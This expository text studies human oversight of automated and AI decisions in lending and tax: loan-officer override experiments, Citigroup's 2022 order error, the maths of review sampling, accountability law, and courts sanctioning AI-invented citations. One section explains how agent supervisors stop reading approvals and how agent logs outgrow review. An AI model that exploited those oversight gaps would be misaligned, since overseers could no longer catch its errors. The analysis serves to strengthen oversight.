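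Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested discretion more directly. They worked with a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the model's recommended credit line. The suppliers with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers.

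Credit risk improved only for customers that were private companies with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model presumably had little information. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but more sales, so some suppliers may have knowingly accepted the risk. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private knowledge explains the results. The suppliers made their largest extra changes for newer customers, about whom they had had little time to learn. The slider may simply have drawn attention to those accounts.

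In a field experiment at a lender, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) found that human evaluators working with an algorithm made better loan decisions than either did alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a few cases in which the evaluator corrected the algorithm's mistake. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse. The most useful overrides came when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another. Showing evaluators these factors hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They approved more good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving significantly more bad ones.

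Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* also reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both the machine's explanation and a lot of information about the applicant. This supports the information condition and may explain why explanations helped less in experiments where people had only the model's own data.

The largest recent study of overrides, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), shows that human discretion has both benefits and drawbacks. It examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company had let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then gave loan officers the final say. For each application, the AI analysed more than 20,000 variables and recommended terms. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the decision.

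| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Average profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers raised average profit by about 9%, but they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. They added more profit when they recorded information that the AI lacked, such as whether the family would support the borrower or why the business had been sued. They did worse when the borrower came from their home town, when they lagged behind colleagues in approvals, during peak hours and around national holidays.

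The 9% depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms, which nobody could observe. That assumption may not hold, because the officers' advantage came mainly from lending more, and larger debts could themselves cause defaults. The comparison between officers' good and bad days is more reliable than the 9%, because a wrong assumption would probably affect both kinds of day.

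In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on loan quality as well as the number of approvals. Officers then used their extra information better and conflicts of interest did less damage, but tiredness did more harm than before. The new incentives helped with independence but did not address the lack of time.

Some reviewers use less discretion than this. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied commercial loans for which a scorecard proposed a risk rating and a manager set the final one. A program could predict the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy, and over time the managers exercised less discretion. They may have come to rely on the scorecard too much, or the scorecard may have improved. High predictability alone does not show carelessness, and neither does a tax officer's approval rate.

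### Supervising AI agents

In most of these studies, people received one score or recommendation at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything to review. As agents improve, a supervisor will also see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested this effect with an earlier kind of AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the worse AI.

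*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the problem worse. Agents repeatedly ask their users for permission, and users who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve. The record of an agent's work, including its plans, searches and calls to other programs, can also grow faster than anyone can read it. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A finance manager who approves an agent's entries because the accounts reconcile is taking a similar shortcut.

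They also warn that people lose the skill to review work they no longer do. An accountant who has not matched payments to invoices for three years may not notice when an agent matches them incorrectly. Their proposed remedies include deliberately pausing before important steps, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them practise regularly without the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research rather than report a new experiment, and some of their evidence on agents comes from programmers' own accounts. Their review gives good reason to expect supervisors to miss errors, but it does not indicate how many wrong ledger entries they would miss. A company can reduce the problem by choosing what its agent includes in a request for approval. In the example of the customer who paid £50 too little for a scratched desk, a reviewer could easily approve a request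 to "post a £50 credit note" without checking it. If the request also shows the customer's original email, the reviewer can check the reason within seconds without relying on the agent's summary.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value. One unit cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

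The trader checked the size before continuing. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, the field the trader looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the latest price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. The trader's reliance on that one field fits the definition of automation bias, although the software was simple.

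At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, found that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed together with one click. The warning about the total value of the basket did not include the figure because of the missing price data. A second window showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

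| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Order as typed | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trading system was designed to spread the sales over the day, which is why so little had been sold when the trader noticed a growing position at 09:07 and cancelled the order three minutes later. In the meantime, an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

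Two groups of employees were supposed to watch for such orders. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, even though its staff were phoning other desks to ask why the market was falling. The other group used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

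The controls that worked best did not depend on anyone's attention. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since, which is a small example of context shift.

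The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. After the error, Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London. A limit like this can stop an error that is obvious from its size, but it would not stop a wrong tax code on a £1,200 invoice.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on loans and defendants with Chen, later turned to the laws that rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. The argument has two steps. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising a model's errors. The policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets the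 agency and the supplier avoid responsibility for it. (Whether the reviewer then takes the blame is a separate matter.)

Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could start. Under this rule, HMRC would have had to show that staff without payroll records could distinguish families who had moved abroad from those who had been on holiday.

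The first step of Green's argument may be too general. Green wrote before most of the field studies above, some of which found that reviewers do correct the model when they have extra information and a reason to doubt it. This weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. But the same studies also found reviewers who made decisions worse, which supports the demand for evidence.

Others accept much of this criticism but would improve human review rather than rely on it less. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, want developers to design agents around the needs of the person supervising them. The EDPS agrees that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It recommends that systems show a confidence level for their results, explain those results and refer unclear cases to a person.

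Another objection to Green's argument is that a weak check may be better than none. If a tax authority would use a flawed system anyway, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors protects some taxpayers. Green's argument is stronger if the authority would have dropped the system without the reassurance of a human check. A survey of what policies require cannot show which case is more common, and the answer probably differs between agencies. Reviewers may also serve other purposes, such as giving people someone to talk to.

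### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tax department's software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the department has about 167 hours for review. It could spend one minute on every output, or ten minutes on each of the 1,000 that a risk score ranks highest. We assume a reviewer catches 40% of errors in one minute and 80% in ten, and that those 1,000 outputs contain 120 of the errors.

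| | One minute on all 10,000 | Ten minutes on the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the outputs reviewed | 200 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 96 |
| Errors missed by the reviewer | 120 | 24 |
| Errors that nobody looks at | 0 | 80 |
| Errors left | 120 | 104 |

The longer review catches more errors only because the risk score is good. It catches 80% of the errors in the riskiest 1,000 outputs, so those outputs must contain more than 100 errors for it to beat the quick review, which catches 80. If a change in the law made the score no better than chance, the riskiest 1,000 would contain about 20 errors. The reviewer would catch 16, leaving 184 across all the outputs.

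The table also assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs they review, the quick review introduces 98 new errors while catching 80, so the department ends up with 218 errors, up from 200. The longer review introduces about nine, because it covers just 880 correct outputs.

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

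*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For the quick review, *c* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.02, so *f* must be below about 0.8%. As software improves, *e* falls and so does this limit. With 20 errors in 10,000 outputs, reviewers who catch 40% of them add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about one in 1,250 correct outputs. This is one reason people can make a strong system worse even when they catch some of its mistakes.

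### Why reviewers need random samples

A department that reviews only the riskiest outputs learns nothing about the other 9,000. It could find and correct 96 errors and report a successful review without knowing that the unreviewed outputs contain 80 more. If it then retrains the risk score on its findings, the score will get better at detecting the kinds of error it already detects.

To learn about the rest, the department has to thoroughly examine a random sample of them. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A department that checks 299 random outputs and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. It cannot conclude that there are no errors, since a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 90 errors in 9,000 outputs.

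In the example, 9,000 outputs contain 80 errors, a rate of 0.9%. A random sample of 299 outputs would contain between two and three errors on average, and would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one.

The figure of 299 holds only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would need 373 outputs with no detected errors to support the same conclusion, and one who catches 40% would need 748. The department can measure the catch rate by adding outputs with known errors to the reviewer's queue. It should also have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the software's, as the most accurate human group in the loan experiment did.

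Sampling takes time away from other review. At ten minutes each, the 299 sampled outputs take about 50 hours, which leaves time to review only 701 of the riskiest outputs. If errors are spread evenly among the riskiest 1,000, the department would catch about 70 errors and miss 130. Without the sample, it would miss 104. The sample is worth the time if it reveals a common cause, such as a wrong tax code, because correcting the code also corrects outputs that nobody has reviewed.

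## Who answers for an automated decision

When a wrong output gets past the checks and the reviewers, the person it affects will want an explanation, and somebody has to pay for the error. Explaining and paying can fall to different people. Suppose the employee who chose the tax code has left the shop that sold a biscuit as a cake. The finance manager could have changed the code but never looked at it. The company owes HMRC £8,333, and a director has to explain the mistake to an inspector.

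### The parts of accountability

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision, accept judgment on it and bear the consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, similarly described it in 2007 as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum that can question and judge them. The forum may be a court, a supervisor, a company's board or a parliament. Accountability also includes putting things right, which often matters most to the person harmed.

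An organisation can do some of these things without the others. The Australian government repaid Robodebt's victims before a Royal Commission had established how the scheme came about. A bank may pay a fine for blocking honest payments while its customers are still waiting for their money.

Accountability also differs from three related notions, as the shop shows.

| Notion | Meaning | Who has it in the shop |
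|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having brought the error about | The employee who chose the code |
| Control | Being able to prevent or correct the error | The finance manager |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay or be penalised | The company |
| Accountability | A duty to explain, accept judgment and bear the consequences | The director, before HMRC and the shareholders |

In a one-person business, all four belong to the same person. Automation tends to separate them, because the people who build a system, run it and sign for its results may work in different departments or companies.

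### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it goes into use, its makers cannot predict what it will do and its operators cannot fully control it. The machine may then cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions.

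Suppose a bank's fraud model retrains itself every night on the latest cases. After a wave of fraud by fake builders, the model starts blocking large first payments to small building firms, and a family loses its builder because an £18,000 deposit does not arrive. No programmer wrote that rule, and no analyst at the bank knew the model had learned it.

The main reply is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. The bank knew its self-retraining model would sometimes block honest payments. It could have tested each night's version before using it, or employed enough people to release wrongly blocked payments within an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this reply for AI agents. They argue that whoever deploys an agent owes others an answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they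 had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability".

This closes the gap over who must explain the outcome and put it right, but not entirely the gap over who is to blame. If the bank took every reasonable precaution and the model still failed, the bank can owe the family an explanation and compensation without deserving blame, and Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in such a case.

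Such cases are probably rarer than the theory suggests. The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not show where a parent lived, and the FCA had told Starling that its sanctions screening was too narrow. Both errors were therefore foreseeable. But neither system learned from data, so these examples provide little evidence of how often a self-training model would surprise its owners.

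### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which blame falls on the wrong person. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using.

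Suppose an AI agent prepares 1,200 supplier payments a day, and a clerk has to approve each one. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 24 seconds per payment. The agent prepares a £90,000 payment to a fraudster imitating a real supplier, and the clerk approves it. The log shows the clerk's name and the time of the click, so an investigation could easily conclude that the clerk was careless, but it would be harder to find out who decided that one person could check 1,200 payments a day.

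The reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. A clerk who had ten minutes per payment and ignored a warning from the real supplier would deserve criticism. The conditions of meaningful review help to establish when blame is fair. It is unfair to blame reviewers for missing an error if they lacked the information, time, competence or authority to correct it, and investigators should then look at whoever designed the job.

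Financial supervisors sometimes do this. At Citigroup, a trader had dismissed the warnings, but the regulators fined the firm for its weak trading controls.

### Taxpayers who blame their software

American taxpayers who blame their software for an error usually lose. They owe the missing tax whatever caused the mistake, so the dispute is normally about the 20% penalty for a substantial understatement. A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, and the most important factor is how hard they tried to work out the right tax.

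In *Bunney* (2000), the US Tax Court wrote that tax software can be no better than the information its user enters, and judges have quoted the remark since. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010) reports a case in which the court found that the taxpayers' own negligence, not a flaw in the tax program TurboTax, had caused the errors. The defense is named after Timothy Geithner, who had used TurboTax for returns that left out some of his taxes before he became Treasury Secretary. In *Morales v. Comm'r*, a couple blamed TurboTax for their wrongly claiming a credit for first-time home buyers. The Tax Court could not check their claim because they had not provided the program's instructions or the information they had entered. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* reports that a man who blamed TurboTax for his errors in 2011 and 2012 also had to pay.

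In a later US Tax Court case, *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, was preparing a joint return. His wife had trust income, reported on a form neither of them had seen before, so he bought a more advanced version of his software to handle it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake entering the rest, and the income did not appear on the return. Neither his own review nor the program's checks caught the error. The court called it an isolated slip and cancelled the $1,859 penalty.

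Candice Busch made a similar mistake, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *No Reasonable Cause Found for Understatement Caused by Data Entry Error*. She typed $21,201.25 of mortgage interest into a program that accepted only whole dollars, and the return showed a deduction of $2,120,125, no tax due and a refund of everything the couple's employers had withheld. The court accepted that people make honest typing errors, but it upheld the penalty because even a quick glance at the return would probably have revealed the error, and the couple had not reviewed the return carefully, if at all. Neither decision sets a precedent.

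No taxpayer in these cases proved that the software had been given the right facts and had then applied the law wrongly. That kind of error is the more important problem with an AI chatbot, which can answer a legal question wrongly even when the user describes the facts carefully. Mock and Shurtz argue in *The TurboTax Defense* that the courts have missed an opportunity to clarify when relying on software is a good defence, and they want the Treasury to issue detailed rules.

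Taxpayers who relied on a person have a stronger defense against penalties. Under a test the Tax Court set out in 2000, the adviser must be a competent professional, and the taxpayer must have supplied accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026) describes a case in which the court excused taxpayers from penalties because they had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises on research credits. The law firm Wood LLP calls reliance on professional advice "a classic way to show that you acted reasonably".

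Courts have a reason to treat reliance on a chatbot differently from reliance on an accountant, even when both give the same wrong advice. An accountant can lose their licence, and a client can sue for negligent advice. Software makers accept much less liability. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, promises to pay penalties and interest that result from a calculation error in its program, but not those that result from a user choosing the wrong category. If courts excused everyone who followed a chatbot, the taxpayer would escape the penalty and often nobody would be accountable for the advice.

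British law works in a similar way but ties the penalty more closely to the taxpayer's behaviour. Under the Finance Act 2007, HMRC can charge a penalty of up to 30% of the lost tax if a return is wrong because the taxpayer failed to take reasonable care. The penalty can reach 70% for a deliberate error and 100% if the taxpayer also concealed it. The standard of care depends on the taxpayer, so HMRC expects more of a large company than of a self-employed decorator.

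If the error was careless, the shop could face a penalty of up to £2,500 on the £8,333. If the shop reported the error before HMRC started asking, the penalty could fall to zero. There would also be no penalty if the shop had taken reasonable care, for example by comparing the snack with HMRC's guidance and keeping a note of its reasoning. It would still owe the VAT and interest. If the shop later discovered the mistake and did not tell HMRC, the law would treat the error as careless from then on.

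A British taxpayer who took reasonable care can avoid a penalty for an agent's mistake, but the rule refers to another "person" acting on the taxpayer's behalf, so it probably does not cover an AI agent. A company that lets an AI agent prepare its VAT return would have to show that its own checks on the AI agent were reasonable.

### Tax advisers and their tools

Tax advisers may rely on software, but they remain responsible for the result. Since January 2024, the tax standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) have included a rule on the use of tools, including AI. Members may "reasonably rely" on tools if they use professional judgment and care, according to The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards*. Using a tool does not release them from any other professional duty.

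How much a member must check depends on the tool. According to the article, there is little need to review a spreadsheet's standard functions in detail, but a member should check the logic, facts and sources of a chatbot's answer, as they would with a colleague's work. The article also points out that a member who had to verify every result would gain little from using the tool.

The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* turns the rule into practical questions for small firms, such as how quickly the supplier updates the software when the law changes. Members also have to know which updates the supplier will not make in time. Congress raised the standard deduction for 2025 halfway through the year, and an adviser whose software still used the old figure would have been responsible for the resulting mistakes. *SSTS 1.4* also favors tools that can report when they find nothing, because a generative model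 may invent an answer instead.

In June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which can discipline people who represent taxpayers, published guidance on AI. The guidance applies existing duties rather than creating new ones, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. Practitioners are fully responsible for work they produce with AI and must verify its facts, citations and calculations. Heads of firms must train staff, vet outside tools and keep records that show compliance. Practitioners may not bill for hours that AI saved them.

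The office also wrote that "final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals". This requires a professional to make the final decision as well as answer for it. Under this guidance, a firm could not let its software prepare and file 5,000 simple returns without anyone reading them, even if the firm accepted full responsibility and paid for every mistake.

### Invented cases in tax disputes

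The clearest recent failures involve citations. Language models sometimes produce references to court cases that do not exist, and several have reached tax courts.

Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Tax Court Memo Decision Warns Practitioners About Misuse of Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces the main passages of *Clinco v. Commissioner*, which the US Tax Court decided in February 2026. Peter Clinco co-owned a restaurant and bar in Los Angeles. The IRS found more than $2.2 million of unreported receipts, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*. His lawyer argued that the IRS's formal notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand, and cited four cases. Judge Mark Holmes found that a language model appeared to have invented three of them. The page cited for one of the three, "Cacchillo v. Commissioner", is from a case about a different kind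 of tax relief.

The IRS had listed the doubtful citations in its own brief. The lawyer did not explain them in his reply and cited the Cacchillo case again. Holmes rejected the argument and called such citations unacceptable, but he imposed no penalty, partly because the record did not prove that the lawyer had used AI. The Tax Court had dealt with invented citations before in procedural orders, which fewer practitioners read.

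The government has made the same mistake. In *Khoja v. Commissioner*, an IRS motion cited a case that does not exist. At a March 2026 hearing, Judge Jennifer Siegel questioned the IRS attorney who signed it about the apparent use of AI and the office's safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026). In *Riddle Aggregates*, a dispute that depended on an appraisal, the IRS withdrew its expert's rebuttal reports after the other side found fabricated citations and other AI-related errors, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Katherine Jordan Quoted on AI-Generated Errors in Tax Court Litigation*.

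State tribunals have had similar cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trust’s Attorney Warned Against AI Use in Property Tax Appeal* (2025) reports that the Oregon Tax Court warned a lawyer who had cited a non-existent precedent in a dispute over farmland. California's Office of Tax Appeals issued its first opinion on fake citations in July 2026, according to California Courts' *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026).

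The person who signed a brief is easy to identify, and these signers do not seem to be in a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A lawyer can look up four citations in a few minutes and has the skill and authority to remove a false one. It therefore matters little to the court whether a made-up case came from a model, an assistant or the lawyer.

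It is clearer who is to blame than what the consequences will be. Holmes told Bloomberg Government that he had seen fewer than a dozen such cases and had not yet punished anyone. The Tax Court can impose up to $25,000 on people who make frivolous arguments, but Gilbert Rothenberg, a former Justice Department tax lawyer, points out that a sound argument with a false citation is not frivolous. More than three-quarters of the court's cases involve taxpayers without a lawyer, who have no professional licence to lose. Clients can suffer too. Clinco lost his argument about the signature, although it may have been hopeless even with real cases.

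### Executives who certify the accounts

American law makes two named people answer for a listed company's accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known about them. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have recently evaluated some of them.

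The officers do not have to make or review each entry. If an AI agent posts two million entries a year, a finance chief who spent one minute on each would need more than 33,000 hours, or over 15 years of full-time work. The certificate covers the system that produces the figures, including how the company tests the agent and what the agent may post without approval. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, then, officers already answer for decisions they did not make.

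An officer can be imprisoned under Section 906 only for knowingly certifying a false report. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 20 if the false certification is wilful. The first person tried under the provision was Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil case ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

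An officer whose AI agent misstated the accounts could claim ignorance more plausibly than Scrushy could, because there might be no accomplice to contradict them. But under section 304, if a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the two officers may have to return a year's bonuses and their profits from selling its shares, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had not accused him of taking part in the fraud there. The rule may not cover every mistake by an agent, however, because an unintentional software error may not count as misconduct.

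Britain has a narrower rule for tax. Since 2009, a senior accounting officer at each large company has had to take reasonable steps to ensure that its systems can calculate its taxes correctly, and to tell HMRC each year whether they were able to do so. An officer who fails must personally pay a £5,000 penalty, which is small for someone in such a post.

### Senior managers at British banks

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibilities at banks and other financial firms to named people. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in one of these areas, the FCA or the PRA can act against the manager for failing to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from "occurring or continuing".

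No senior manager is responsible for AI specifically. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms did not need a new post for it. In practice, the chief operations officer usually oversees technology and the chief risk officer oversees risk controls. Addleshaw Goddard argues that this does not relieve other managers of responsibility. The executive in charge of lending, for example, would still be responsible for how an AI tool treats loan applicants.

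A case from before the spread of AI agents shows what regulators may expect of executives. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the platform. Most British financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about bought-in AI, so other executives may be taking a similar risk.

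It is harder to say what steps are reasonable when a tool makes decisions itself. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after successful tests, knowing it will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can completely prevent. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but says the current rules leave the matter open to dispute.

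A manager's decision to approve the tool may be easier to defend than what the manager does afterwards. If the tool handles 10,000 cases a month, it seriously harms 500 customers in the first month. A manager who measured the results and withdrew the tool would have a good defence. One who learned about the failures from newspapers after six months would have allowed serious harm to 3,000 customers, and would find it difficult to justify failing in the duty to prevent a breach from continuing.

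In its report of 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee found that the FCA and the Bank of England were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on AI. Witnesses had told the committee that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools. The committee also appears to have heard that fear of personal liability was discouraging some firms from using AI.

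The replies appeared on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. The FCA pointed to a 2024 document explaining how the senior managers' rules apply to AI, and to the Mills Review, its study of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see" and said it would build on its 2023 principles for managing models. The FCA's 2024 document is of limited help to a manager whose firm has since deployed AI agents, and the Mills Review does not settle what counts as a reasonable step now.

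### Finnish officials and automated tax decisions

Public officials can face stricter accountability than bank managers. Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions and allows anyone harmed by an unlawful act to seek the official's punishment and claim damages. This rule depends on an official having made the decision. When the Finnish Tax Administration began using software to issue decisions, taxpayers could no longer identify the official responsible.

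In November 2019 Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who examines whether public authorities follow the law, published three decisions on automated decision-making in taxation. She found that the constitution required automated decisions to have a basis in an Act of Parliament, but the Tax Administration had introduced them through its own internal decisions, which were not transparent. She also found that the arrangements did not meet the constitutional rules on official accountability. Taxpayers received too little explanation of their assessments, and when the Tax Administration asked them for more information about their returns, it was unclear how the software took their answers into account.

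The ombudsman's criticism applied even to correct tax assessments, because they too could come from a process in which nobody had clear legal responsibility for them. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had already sent back two government bills on automated decisions at other agencies and asked for a general solution.

Finland's new rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. According to a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, they are part of the country's general laws on administrative procedure and information management, with separate provisions for taxation and customs. An agency may automate a decision only by using rules that people have written in advance. It must formally decide to adopt the process before using it, and must document the process and who is responsible for it.

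Under the reform, officials answer for the rules behind a million tax assessments, whereas a tax officer used to answer for each one. This makes it easier to find who is responsible for a faulty rule, but one official's mistake can now do far more damage. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the taxpayer bore the cost of a letter that no official had read, because no human had made a decision. The Nordic report singles out Finland's handling of liability for automated decisions as something its neighbours could learn from.

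### Several agents and one refusal

When AI agents are involved in a decision, it may be clear who is liable for it but very hard to explain it. Suppose a lender used to refuse applicants who spent more than 35% of their income on debts and has recently raised the limit to 40%. Three agents handle an application from someone who spends 38%.

| Agent | What it does | What its own log shows |
|---|---|---|
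| Search agent | Fetches the lending policy, but finds the old version | A successful search |
| Analysis agent | Compares 38% with the limit of 35% | A correct calculation |
| Coordinating agent | Refuses the loan because the applicant's debts are too high | A refusal that follows the policy it received |

The lender is liable for the refusal, whichever agent caused it. But the applicant's debts were within the real limit, so the reason in the refusal letter is misleading. To find this out, an employee would have to connect three logs, none of which contains a person's name, and notice that the policy was out of date.

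Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe related problems in a real system of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual work had taken several days. An internal audit revealed that the agents had been using a policy that had since been replaced, so they asked some customers for checks that were no longer needed. The system also logged the agents' tool use, but nobody could match the logs to the customers' cases. Guda and colleagues report on their own deployment at one lender, so it is unclear how common such faults are.

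They argue that when one agent passes work to another, it becomes unclear who made the decision, and that this can itself put the lender in breach of US law. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons that describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Strictly, the law requires the reasons to be accurate but does not require a human to make the decision. A lender that does not know what each agent contributed can still be sued, but it cannot be sure that its reasons are true.

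US bank supervisors offer little specific help with generative AI or AI agents. Their revised April 2026 guidance on managing models excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves them to banks' general risk management.

Guda and colleagues recommend attaching the same case number to every message between agents in a case, and recording which version of a policy each agent used. Such a record would have made the outdated policy easier to trace. They also prove mathematically that an automated check on the record can determine whether the system followed their five control rules in a given case. The proof does not show that the rules were right or that the customer got a fair decision.

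Even a complete record of the agents' work does not identify who should answer for it. In Guda and colleagues' system, the agents used shared service accounts, which are logins that belong to no particular employee. These accounts had far wider permissions than any one task needed, and auditors found no recorded justification for some of them.

Baum and colleagues suggest a way to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The person in charge sets an agent's goals, limits and conditions for calling in a human, then inspects the results and adjusts the instructions. They distinguish four ways this can fail, each with a different source of responsibility. Their scheme might apply to the refused loan as follows.

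| Failure | What went wrong with the loan | Who might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody told the agents to use only the current policy | The manager who set their instructions |
| Translation | The manager asked for the current policy, but the old one stayed in the database | The team that built the system |
| Compliance | The agent had clear instructions and the right document, but used an old copy | The executive who approved the agent for this work |
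| Inspection | Refusals rose after the limit went up, and nobody asked why | The manager who reviews the results |

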